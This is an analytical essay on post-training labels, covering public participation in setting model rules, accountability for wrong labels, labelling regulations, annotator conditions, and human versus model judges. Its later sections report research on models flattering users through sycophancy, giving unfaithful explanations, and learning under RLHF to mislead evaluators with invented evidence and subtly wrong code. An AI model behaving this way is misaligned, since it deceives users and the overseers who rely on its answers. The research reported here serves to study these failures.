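Internal reviewers at OpenAI made the final decisions. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) quotes one adopted change, which clarified that the model may write political content for a broad audience whatever the topic, party or politician. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI declined to allow more political content tailored to particular people, citing the risk of mass targeting, and postponed a decision on erotica for adults. Many participants had supported allowing both. OpenAI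 did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

### Whether taking part matters in itself

The previous section described models that estimate a group's average judgement roughly as well as a few of its members. If a future model could predict every vote in Anthropic's experiment, a developer might see no reason to run the experiment.

Huang and colleagues draw on the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that AI alignment should look for principles people regard as fair rather than try to find the true morality and program it into machines. People who dislike a result may still accept it if the procedure gave everyone an equal say, which even an accurate prediction of their votes would not do.

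Participants can also raise issues that the developer didn't ask about. A developer who predicts votes on its own 21 statements learns nothing about the 1,127 that participants added. Discussion may also change participants' minds. These are weaker reasons to ask people, because a good enough model might predict the new statements and the outcome of the discussion too. The argument from fair procedure would still hold if it could, though someone who cares only about how well the trained model behaves can reasonably reject that argument.

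Even if the argument is right, it doesn't justify human labels throughout post-training. An annotator paid to apply a company's guidelines has little more say over the model than a machine doing the same work. Kirk and colleagues call participation "thin" even in projects like theirs, because participants don't usually share in the benefits. The argument is strongest for setting the rules and deciding how to combine people's preferences, which require thousands of participants rather than millions of labels. PRISM's 1,500 participants earned about £16,000 in total, at £9 an hour for an average of 70 minutes, so cost is not a good reason for a leading developer to avoid this work.

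### Objections to representative panels

In PRISM, identity had some influence on what people discussed: 11 per cent of the statistical links between personal traits and choice of topic were significant, compared with about 1 per cent expected by chance. Most links were too weak to detect, which could support the objection that demographic categories explain too little to be worth balancing, but the test did not cover how people rated answers. People from different backgrounds often wrote nearly identical prompts and still disagreed about the answers.

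People within a demographic group differ from one another, which is a good reason not to treat one Black woman or one Brazilian as a spokesperson for a group, but a weaker reason to give up on representative samples. A truly random sample reflects differences in religion, temperament and experience even if nobody measures them. The problem is more serious for panels that recruit volunteers and then balance them by age and gender, because people who sign up for paid online tasks may differ from everyone else in ways that balancing doesn't correct.

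No sample can include everyone a model affects. The participants in Anthropic's experiment were American, PRISM and OpenAI's study required English, and Community Alignment covers five countries. Even within one country, a representative sample gives imprecise estimates for small groups. A sample of 1,000 people contains about ten members of a group that makes up 1 per cent of the population. If the group is evenly split on a question, an estimate from those ten has a margin of error of about 31 percentage points. Developers can recruit extra members of small groups, but they first have to decide which groups matter. They can also say plainly whose views a model reflects, which few do now.

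The most serious objection is that developers can ignore the public's preferences. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* argues that Claude's constitution places Anthropic above everyone else, and that the document is so thorough that it makes questions look settled when they should be left to public debate. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents public feedback as a way to keep humanity in control of AI, but the company's own reviewers decided which public proposals to accept.

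OpenAI may have had good reasons for rejecting some proposals. Participants judged one conversation at a time, so they had little reason to consider the effects of sending tailored political messages to millions of people. But a developer that can reject any result is only consulting the public. To share power, as the argument for participation requires, it would have to do more, such as commit before the vote to adopting whatever passes a stated threshold, or at least publish each rejected proposal with the reason. OpenAI released its participants' responses, so outsiders can check its account of what people wanted, but they can't do the same for the preference data behind its models.

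## Who answers for a label

Somebody has to be accountable for a training label even when it raises no question of representation. Accountability means that an identifiable party can explain the label, correct it and bear consequences for it. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice because a label marked similar advice as safe, the patient and the regulator will want to know how that happened and who will fix it.

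Whoever answers for a label has to be able to explain it and correct it. Explaining it requires knowing which rule the labeller applied and what information the labeller had. Correcting it may involve fixing thousands of other labels affected by the same misunderstanding, and the developer has to retrain any model that has already learned from the label. The responsible party might also have to pay a fine or compensation, or lose a professional licence. A model can generate an explanation and a new label, but it can't bear these consequences. Every pipeline therefore needs an accountable person or organisation, but people disagree about whether a person also has to write the label.

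### One label in two pipelines

Suppose a user who takes lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, asks about taking ibuprofen for back pain. The model answers that the usual dose is fine for as long as the pain lasts, and the answer is labeled "safe". The label is wrong because regular ibuprofen use can weaken lisinopril's effect, and the two drugs together can damage the kidneys. Either of these pipelines could have produced the label.

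| Step | Human pipeline | Model pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Write the rule | The developer's safety team, with a doctor's advice | The same team, as a constitution or labelling prompt |
| Apply the rule | A nurse on contract to a data vendor | A model judge |
| Check the label | Another contractor, on a sample | A second model, and a person on a sample |
| Accept the data | A manager at the developer, who reads the vendor's quality report | The same manager, who reads a report on how often the judge agreed with people |
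| Approve the model's release | A senior executive | The same executive |

The pipelines differ mainly in who applies the rule. In both, people write the rule and approve the release, and those with the most authority probably never see the ibuprofen answer.

After a complaint, the developer with a human pipeline can ask the vendor to find the nurse, who may explain that the guidelines didn't mention drug interactions, or may not remember that answer among hundreds. The developer with a model pipeline can run the judge again on the same answer, add a line about drug interactions to the rule, and relabel the whole dataset. At Lambert's estimated prices for preference judgements, relabelling 100,000 answers would cost about $100,000 with people and less than $1,000 with a model. A model pipeline therefore makes it much easier to repair every label with the same fault, although the developer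 has a better chance of learning a labeller's reasons when the labeller is a person.

### The case for a human author

Andreas Matthias set out the main worry in *The responsibility gap* (2004). People are normally responsible for what they could foresee and control. The manufacturer and operator of a machine that learns may both be unable to predict what it will do, so it seems unfair to blame either, and blaming the machine achieves nothing. If a model judge passes the ibuprofen answer for reasons its developer could not have anticipated, the mistake may seem to be nobody's fault. A nurse who passes it knows what the label means and could have chosen differently.

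The nurse can also give reasons, whereas a model's stated reasons may have little to do with what produced its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the correct answer was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, and justified wrong answers with plausible arguments that almost never mentioned the pattern. People misreport their reasons too, but others can verify a nurse's qualifications, and another clinician can press the nurse for a better explanation.

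Research on dataset documentation also draws attention to the people behind labels. Electronic components come with datasheets describing how they behave, and *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2021) proposes a similar document for datasets. Its questions include who created the dataset, who collected the data and how much they were paid, whom to contact, and whether there is a list of known errors.

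Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022), in *CrowdWorkSheets*, extended this approach to annotation. They object to treating crowdworkers as interchangeable, because a worker's experience affects how they understand a task. Even professional expertise can cause errors. In a study they cite, medical experts were more likely than laypeople to say a text stated a link between two medical terms when it did not, because they already knew the link was real. Recording only that a clinician labelled the text would not reveal this kind of error.

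Under their framework, developers should record the exact instructions, how they chose the annotators, which platform they used, what they paid, and whether annotators could ask questions. Developers should also explain how individual responses relate to the final labels. If two nurses call the ibuprofen answer safe and a third objects, a majority vote labels it "safe" and drops the objection, which might have been the most useful part of the record.

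This literature supports keeping records more strongly than it supports having people write every label. A developer could answer most of the same questions about a model judge by recording its version, its prompt and how often it disagreed with other judges. The questions about pay, risk to workers and the right to withdraw apply only to people, but they concern the developer's obligations to annotators, not the annotators' responsibility for the labels.

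### Why the developer is responsible either way

The usual reply to Matthias is that developers choose to use a model judge. A company that knows its judge makes mistakes, and still trains a medical chatbot on the judge's labels, has accepted that risk. It can be responsible for the outcome without foreseeing the particular mistake about ibuprofen, just as a hospital can be liable for a faulty machine even if nobody on its staff predicted the failure.

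The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that goes on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. The manufacturer cannot escape liability by blaming the contractor or model that wrote a label. If the manufacturer refuses a court order to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective, so the manufacturer has a good reason to keep records.

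Adding people can make responsibility harder to assign, because each contributor can truthfully say that someone else could have prevented the harm. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of many hands in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). The human pipeline in the table involves at least five parties. If a label causes harm, the nurse can blame the guidelines, and the safety team can blame the nurse.

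Defenders of AI feedback add that a published constitution is easier to inspect than thousands of human choices recorded without reasons. A reader can object to a specific principle, but could not work out from InstructGPT's comparisons what its labellers believed about medical risk. Before adopting a new rule, a developer can also have a model judge apply it to old answers to see how many labels would change.

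However, the constitution is not enough to explain an individual label. The principle "Choose the answer that is less likely to cause harm" is reasonable, but it leads to the wrong label if the judge model lacks information about a relevant drug interaction. In the experiment by Bai and colleagues, the judge applied a randomly drawn principle to each pair of answers, so to explain a label, a developer would need to know which principle it applied and have the exact version of the judge. If another company runs that model and withdraws it, nobody can repeat the labelling.

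The reply is therefore right about consequences, because the developer can bear them whether a person or a model wrote the label. A model pipeline has the advantage in explaining and correcting labels only if the developer keeps enough information to reconstruct what the judge did.

### What laws and standards require

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act makes providers of high-risk systems responsible for how their data is labelled, but it does not require people to write the labels. Article 10 includes annotation and labelling in the data governance these providers must carry out, and requires data to be as free of errors as possible. The technical documentation must describe labelling procedures, in what the Act calls "datasheets". Article 17 requires providers to set out the responsibilities of managers and staff, including for data labelling. Article 14 covers human oversight of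 systems in use, so it does not require anyone to review the training labels.

These duties do not yet apply, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it came into force on 27 July 2026. They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as many medical devices. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Omnibus also extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, which could help developers check whether labels treat some groups worse than others.

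The duties on general-purpose models, which include the models behind chatbots, took effect on 2 August 2025. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that the Omnibus did not suspend or defer them. Under Article 53, a developer must publish a summary of the content used for training. The European Commission's template for this summary covers both pretraining and post-training and has a section on synthetic data. A reader of the summary might therefore learn that models generated some of the data, but not who accepted the ibuprofen label.

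#### China

China has the most detailed rules on labelling. Article 8 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, requires providers to write clear labelling rules, assess the quality of the labels, check samples for accuracy and train the labelling staff. One English translation limits the article to "manual tagging", but the Chinese term covers data labelling of any kind. Providers must also explain their labelling rules to the authorities during inspections.

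The State Administration for Market Regulation's national standard, *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It defines annotation as work done by hand or by automated means, so a model may write the labels. The organisation that runs the annotation is directly responsible for its quality, and the same person may not both label and review in one task. Human checkers must sample every batch. For safety data, at least one reviewer must approve every item, and the whole batch is void if more than 5 per cent of the items fail.

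The standard also requires a log of each correction that records the original annotator, the person who made the correction, both versions of the label and the time of each. This is nearly a complete record of what is needed to hold someone accountable for a label. If the ibuprofen answer were in a Chinese safety dataset, an investigator should be able to find the reviewer who approved it.

The national standard is recommended rather than mandatory, although a companion standard that supports the registration and testing of AI services refers developers to it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated the companion standard. The records serve the state's idea of safety, which includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule, as CSET points out in a note to its translation of the 2024 draft. An annotator can therefore be fully accountable to a regulator for enforcing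 a rule that the public had no part in choosing.

#### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) comes closest to expecting expert human labels, but only for software that counts as a medical device. Its *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) covers software that marks possible disease in medical images. To test such software, the manufacturer needs a reference standard (the FDA's term for ground truth), which can come from a biopsy, a laboratory test, a later examination or clinicians' judgement. If clinicians supply it, the FDA recommends reporting how many took part, their qualifications and how the manufacturer combined their judgements.

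The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) asks for similar information about annotators in general, including their expertise, their instructions and how disagreements are settled. These documents are recommendations, so a manufacturer can propose another approach. They mainly address whether the reference labels are accurate enough to test the device. A biopsy result is acceptable even though it doesn't come from a clinician's opinion, which suggests that the aim isn't to have a person to blame.

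#### American state laws on frontier models

State laws on the most advanced models concern the developer's overall conduct. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

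None of the three requires human labels or human review of labels. They could still affect labelling indirectly, because California can penalise a large developer that does not follow its own published framework. If a developer promised in its framework that doctors would review its medical safety data, it would have to keep that promise. Another California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data that covers the types of labels and any use of synthetic data.

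| Rule | Must people write labels? | Must people review labels? | Disclosure or records |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | No | Not specifically | Labelling procedures and staff responsibilities |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (since August 2025) | No | No | Public summary of training content |
| China's Interim Measures | No | Sample checks | Labelling rules, for inspectors |
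| China's annotation standard (recommended) | No | Every safety item, and a sample of every batch | Named log of reviews and corrections |
| FDA guidance (recommended) | Only if expert judgement is the reference standard | Method for settling disagreements | Annotators' number and qualifications |
| California, New York and Illinois frontier laws | No | No | Safety frameworks and incident reports |

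Outside medicine, these rules mostly require developers to keep records or publish information, and China's standard adds a human sign-off for safety data. They therefore give almost no support to the claim that accountability requires human-written labels.

### The annotators behind the labels

The argument for human authorship depends on annotators who understand the task, exercise judgement and can explain that judgement later. Commercial annotation often looks different. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a network of brokers, including Mercor and Surge, that recruit lawyers, programmers and other professionals to train models for companies such as OpenAI and Meta. Some of the work pays $150 an hour or more, so the annotators may be highly qualified, but they work for the broker, not the developer.

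The journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people in this line of work for *You Could Be Next*, which 科技迷M (2026) published in Chinese as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*. Managers referred to the developer only as "the client" and to each project by a code name. Workers who guessed the client's identity could not tell anyone, even colleagues. They were so afraid of breaking these terms that they invented code names for the code names when discussing their work online. One woman's first project stopped without warning after two days.

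These terms make it hard for an annotator to explain or correct anything. A nurse who doesn't know which chatbot her labels trained can't notice that it gives bad advice about ibuprofen, and she may have no one to tell after the project ends. Confidentiality has legitimate uses, such as protecting an unreleased product. The broker may also know exactly who each worker is. Mercor, for example, runs background checks and installs software that records activity to the second, but the software only measures how long people work and doesn't record why they chose a label.

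Time pressure makes labels less dependable. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15. It found that 87 per cent were regularly assigned tasks they had not been adequately trained for. More than half of those who worked to an estimated time per task said it was often too short to do the task accurately. The union campaigns for these workers and the sample is small, so the figures may not hold for the whole industry. However, Dzieza's interviewees described the same pressure.

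Annotators may also report someone else's judgement. Díaz and colleagues describe how crowdworkers often try to guess what the requester wants in ambiguous cases, because they assume the requester knows more and have no easy way to ask. If the nurse approves the ibuprofen answer because the client seems to dislike cautious answers, the label is human-authored but does not reflect a clinical opinion.

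In other cases a person only edits a machine's work. *AI时代，数据标注员“仅会点鼠标”不够用了* (母, 2026) reports that Chinese annotators who used to spend five minutes marking up an image now spend about one minute correcting a machine's draft. Listing these annotators as a dataset's authors would hide where most of its labels came from.

#### Annotators who use chatbots

Some annotators give the work to a chatbot without saying so. A retail expert in Dzieza's report had to write requests that a model would fail. When the time allowed for each request fell from eight hours to three and a half, the expert turned off the monitoring software and asked Copilot and ChatGPT for help, then had another chatbot make the result sound more human. The data companies prohibit this because they sell verified human expertise.

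Nobody knows how often model-written text is submitted as human work in commercial post-training data. The best evidence comes from academic crowdsourcing. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Forty-four of the 100 had seen answers they believed a model had written. Among those with more than five years' experience, the figure was 60 per cent, which suggests that less experienced researchers may be missing some cases. Earlier studies cited in the paper estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of crowdworkers used models to produce text, and reported that 34 per cent of participants on Prolific admitted using them for open-ended questions.

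These figures are for written answers, and people have less to gain from a chatbot when they only choose between two options. The figures also count everyone who used a chatbot at all, not the share of answers affected. But undisclosed use can do damage even when several people label each item. If three people labelled each item and a random third of all labels secretly came from the same chatbot, it would supply at least two of the three labels on about 26 per cent of items. The developer would mistake repeated output from one model for agreement between independent people.

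Detection is unreliable. The 44 researchers who had noticed the problem relied mostly on a machine-like writing style and suspiciously fast completion to identify it, and only five had used automatic detectors. Just over half excluded the affected answers, while 14 per cent kept them in the data with no special treatment. Nine of the survey's 155 respondents said they had used generative AI to help fill it in.

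Researchers can take better precautions. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), a study of how people label posts about well-being, prohibited AI use, blocked known browser agents and flagged participants who selected or copied text. It excluded the flagged labels and the work of anyone who failed two of the three attention checks in a set of 30 posts. The researchers acknowledge that no such protocol can completely rule out AI use.

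A label that an annotator secretly had a chatbot write is harder to account for than one from an openly synthetic pipeline. The record names a person who didn't make the judgement, and nobody kept the prompt or the model's version. Developers who need to know where their labels came from may do better to let annotators use models and require them to disclose it, except on tasks that depend on people's own views.

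### A label, a sign-off or a record

Accountability requires a record. For the ibuprofen answer, the record would include the text the labeller saw, the version of the rule, any dissenting labels and later corrections, and the name of the person who accepted the batch. It would also identify the labeller and, if the labeller was a model, give its version and prompt. To protect workers' privacy while keeping labels traceable, a vendor could replace workers' names with codes and reveal the names only to an investigator.

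A record helps only after the damage, so when a wrong label could lead to serious injury, somebody with relevant knowledge should also approve the rule and the data before training. This is also the most defensible reading of the demand that a named person answer for medical labels. The approval has to involve real work. Reviewing 100,000 answers at two minutes each takes more than 3,300 hours, or roughly two years for one full-time reviewer. At five seconds each, it takes less than four weeks, but the reviewer can do little except agree.

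A hurried sign-off can be worse than none, because it gives others someone to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how people with little control over an automated system can end up blamed for its failures. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Reviewers avoid this position only if they have enough time, can see the evidence and have the authority to reject a batch. China's requirement that reviewers approve every safety item puts a name in the log, but it doesn't ensure that the reviewer had enough time, evidence or authority.

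Accountability rarely requires a person to write the label. A pharmacist who wrote the rule on drug interactions, tested the model judge on difficult cases and could stop the release would be able to explain the ibuprofen label and get it corrected. An anonymous nurse who had three minutes to write the label, no contact with the developer and a confidentiality agreement could do neither.

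## Whether people or models judge truth better

Labels often merge three questions: which answer people like, which is true, and which a given source supports. Suppose a user asks whether astronauts on the Moon can see the Great Wall of China. The answer "Yes, it's the only human structure visible from there" is false, but a reader who has heard it before may prefer it to a plain "no". If the developer gives the model a tourist brochure that repeats the myth, the brochure supports "yes".

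Only people can settle what people like. The other two questions have answers that don't depend on who is asked, so a model could judge them better than a person can.

### Why more preference labels do not help

If 60 per cent of annotators prefer a confident false answer to a true one, a standard reward model learns to score the false answer higher by

gap = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

With 100 labels, the margin of error on this gap is about 0.40. With 10,000 it is about 0.04, so the developer has a more precise estimate of the same wrong preference. Majority votes become less accurate as more such annotators are added. The true answer wins about 32 per cent of majority votes among five annotators, but only 2 per cent among 101.

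In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when such a preference makes a model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with or flatter users who are wrong. For a prompt that states a false belief, they compare answers that agree with the user to answers that correct the user, and convert each win rate into log-odds using the formula above. If the reward model fits the annotators' choices and training is light, sycophancy increases when the average of these log-odds is positive.

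Because the average is of log-odds, a few strong rejections can outweigh many mild preferences. Suppose agreeing answers win 60 per cent of the time in nine pairings out of ten, and 1 per cent of the time in the tenth. The average is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so light training would make the model correct users more often, although annotators usually preferred agreement. The change is also proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the starting model agrees with the user. This is 0.25 for a model that agrees half the time and about 0.01 for one that agrees 1 per cent of the time, so a model that almost never agrees with a user's error is hard to shift.

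Shapira and colleagues generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user for each factual prompt in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common on those prompts and rarer on the others.

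The proposed remedy lowers the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. To apply it, the developer has to know which beliefs are false, and preference labels don't contain that information.

### How much people reward agreement

The early evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data for 23 features, then tested which features predicted the annotators' choices. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about six percentage points.

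"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested the preference model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. The model scored a persuasive defence of a misconception above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the defence, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45 per cent of the time.

Agreeing with the user is a fault only when the user is wrong, and later work separates those cases from the ones where the user is right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a model to grade answers in three human preference datasets on how far they agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The figures below show, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

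| Dataset | All claims | True factual claims | False moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's crowdworkers) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (visitors to a public site) | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (paid annotators in five countries) | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Not all human preference data therefore rewards flattery. Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own prompts, and Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes people favour agreement more, because they may share the misconception in the prompt. The comparison can't confirm this conjecture, because the datasets also differ in their instructions and in how varied the answers are. The grader matched the majority of three human labellers on 92 per cent of 299 test examples.

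In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and began withdrawing it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of their own conversations, which probably weakened the main reward that had been holding sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in a small trial liked it. OpenAI had changed several things at once, so the case doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

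Preference training may not be the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on Olmo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3 after each stage of training. After instruction tuning, each model's sycophancy score was already at least 92 per cent of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

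This is good evidence that developers should look for sycophancy in their example answers as well. It is weaker evidence in defence of human preferences, because Olmo 3's preference pairs came from a large and a small model, and no humans chose between the answers. The example answers also came mostly from other models, which may have become sycophantic during their own preference training.

People can also like an assistant less for the behaviour that keeps it accurate. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared versions of GPT-5.4-mini given different instructions. When a simulated user repeatedly challenged the model's answers to factual questions, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9 per cent of the time, against 59.6 per cent for the ordinary version and 8.7 per cent for a strongly sycophantic one. About 400 people also used the model, half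 to discuss policy questions and half to improve emails, and they rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others. However, they did not rate its answers to the factual questions, and the policy questions had no correct answer, so the study doesn't show that people would reject a correction they could check.

### When training makes errors harder to catch

A model trained on human approval can mislead even annotators who are trying to find the truth. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* with two seven-billion-parameter models. One answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer, and the other wrote programs. The researchers paid evaluators more for correct verdicts and gave them three minutes per question or ten minutes per program.

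For the questions, one version of the training used a reward model based on Chatbot Arena preferences. After this training, the share of answers that evaluators approved rose by 9.4 percentage points, while the share that were correct fell by 1.8 points, a figure that *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reproduces. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 46.7 per cent of its answers before and 70.2 per cent afterwards. The trained model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to make arguments with subtle logical gaps.

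The result was similar for programming, although the reward came from tests rather than people's preferences. Wen and colleagues rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because they had noticed that evaluators usually tried only a couple of simple inputs. Approval rose by 14.3 points, but the programs were barely more correct, and the evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3 to 45.7 per cent. Training on an incomplete automatic check can therefore teach a model to write convincing errors, just as training on a hurried person's judgments can.

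The models were small and are now old, and the time limits were tight. The experiment is evidence against hurried human labels, but it relied on careful human labels for the reading questions, where groups of three to five readers with no time limit decided the correct answers.

### Checking facts with sources

The evidence that models have overtaken ordinary annotators is strongest for fact checking. *Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Yang et al., 2024) introduced SAFE, which splits a long answer into separate facts, searches Google for each one and has a model decide whether the results support it. SAFE agreed with crowdworkers on 72 per cent of about 16,000 facts. The researchers re-examined 100 of the disagreements and found that SAFE was right in 76 and the crowdworkers in 19. If those cases are typical, the crowdworkers were wrong on at least 21 per cent of all facts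 and SAFE on at least 5 per cent. SAFE also cost less than a twentieth as much as the crowdworkers.

The crowdworkers could consult only preset Wikipedia pages, while SAFE could search the web. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) gave three annotators full internet access and used their majority verdict as ground truth. SAFE matched that verdict on about 84 per cent of facts. A newer system, BAFE, matched it on 89 per cent while making one search per fact instead of five. This test counts every disagreement as the model's mistake, so it can't show that a model is more accurate than the annotators. It does show that three people with full internet access are a much stronger standard than one crowdworker with a few pages.

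Access to the source also matters more than the choice of model. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested three model judges, whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, on whether 1,100 claims were supported by a document. Their balanced accuracy was 0.565 to 0.587 without the document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of unsupported claims a judge flags and the share of supported claims it accepts, so guessing scores 0.5. In another test, a judge given only the most relevant 11 per cent of the source found 98 per cent as many errors as it did with the whole source, but raised slightly more false alarms.

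One example shows why a better model can't make up for a missing source. A user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an assistant replied that the passages it had retrieved didn't include the cost. But one passage gave a price range per square foot. A judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts, but flagged the error when it could read the passages.

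Developers often give a model judge a reference answer. A human-written reference is useful when a question has one right answer but risky when it has many. When Kumar and colleagues asked a judge to check summaries against a news article, it wrongly flagged 31 per cent of the correct sentences. When they added a good human-written summary, it flagged 70 per cent, apparently because it treated anything missing from that summary as unsupported. On questions with a single correct answer, a reference improved the judge's accuracy.

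Models still need checking even when they have the source. *GauntletScore* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the latest models from four leading developers added unsupported claims at rates of 6.5 to 19.2 per cent, according to a public leaderboard run by the company Vectara.

### What experts add

Many important claims, such as whether a patient's symptoms call for an ambulance, can't be settled by a search. For *HealthBench* (2025), OpenAI had 262 physicians write criteria for 5,000 health conversations, and a model then marked answers against those criteria. On criteria that physicians had also marked, the model agreed with individual physicians about as well as they agreed with one another.

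The physicians contributed mainly by specifying what a good answer should contain, rather than by writing one. They could improve on answers from September 2024 models but not on those from April 2025 models. *PRBench* (2026) applies the same approach to law and finance.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) compared finished work, such as reports and spreadsheets, from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals chose between a model's work and another professional's without knowing which was which. Two experts agreed on 71 per cent of comparisons, and an automated grader agreed with an expert on 66 per cent. The grader agreed with experts nearly as often as they agreed with each other, but because experts disagreed on 29 per cent of comparisons, they are an imprecise standard for judging the grader.

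Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, argue that agreement with human labels proves little when the labels are poor. They looked at papers that compared model judges with human ratings of summaries' fluency. One paper gave the judge its own definition of fluency, another gave none, and both used different scales from the original annotators. The judges may have matched the labels reasonably well while measuring something other than what the annotators rated.

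*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case for expert judgement in work with no single right answer. For the study, 47 professionals wrote 413 business problems, such as a German hiring decision that involves a works council, and gave each a checklist of 5 to 10 things a good answer would cover. Two experts graded every answer against the checklist and a general rubric. An answer counted as solving the problem if it met at least 60 per cent of the checklist and averaged at least 3 out of 5 on the rubric. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, solved 56.9 per cent. On the 33 problems that experts also answered, the experts' answers solved 92.4 per cent.

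This gap probably exaggerates the experts' advantage. The professionals had to revise each problem, about 30 times on average, until a smaller model met at most 60 per cent of the problem's checklist. The experts who wrote the 33 answers had also written the problems and checklists, so they knew what the graders would look for.

*EuroExec* is more informative about judging. Arnal and colleagues had experts and DeepSeek v4-Pro grade the answers, then compared their rankings using Kendall's τ. Without ties, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order is (1 + τ)/2. Two experts agreed on about 67 per cent of pairs (τ = 0.34), and the model and an expert agreed on about 74 per cent (τ = 0.47).

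This result suggests that the judge ranks answers about as well as one expert does, but is less reliable at deciding whether an answer is good enough. A ranking is enough for preference data, but a label such as "correct" or "safe" requires deciding whether an answer meets a standard. Arnal and colleagues dismiss the result as a side effect of the judge exaggerating the differences between models. The judge did exaggerate them, giving Fable 5 an average of 4.54 where experts gave 4.14, and the weakest model 2.72 where experts gave 3.04. But stretching the scores can't raise τ, because τ depends only on the order of the answers.

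#### Errors in expert-made answer keys

Experts also make mistakes, and the way developers collect hard questions makes those mistakes more common in the resulting set. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions written by subject experts. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse compared the exam's chemistry and biology answers with published research and estimated that about 29 per cent were wrong. The exam's organisers later reviewed a similar group of questions and estimated that about 18 per cent had wrong answers.

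The organisers had rejected questions that leading models could answer, and a question with a wrong answer key almost always passes that filter. Suppose 5 per cent of submitted questions have a wrong key and models correctly answer 90 per cent of the rest. Out of 1,000 questions, the filter keeps the 50 with wrong keys and 95 of the others, so about a third of the final set has wrong keys. The same thing can happen when a developer selects training problems that current models fail. Someone other than the problem's author therefore needs to check each answer, with enough time to work through it.

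### Why model judges fail together

Taking a majority vote among several model judges removes only their independent errors, as it does with human annotators. If eleven judges are each wrong 20 per cent of the time, and half of each judge's errors come from a misconception they all share, the majority is still wrong about 10 per cent of the time, and adding more judges doesn't lower that rate.

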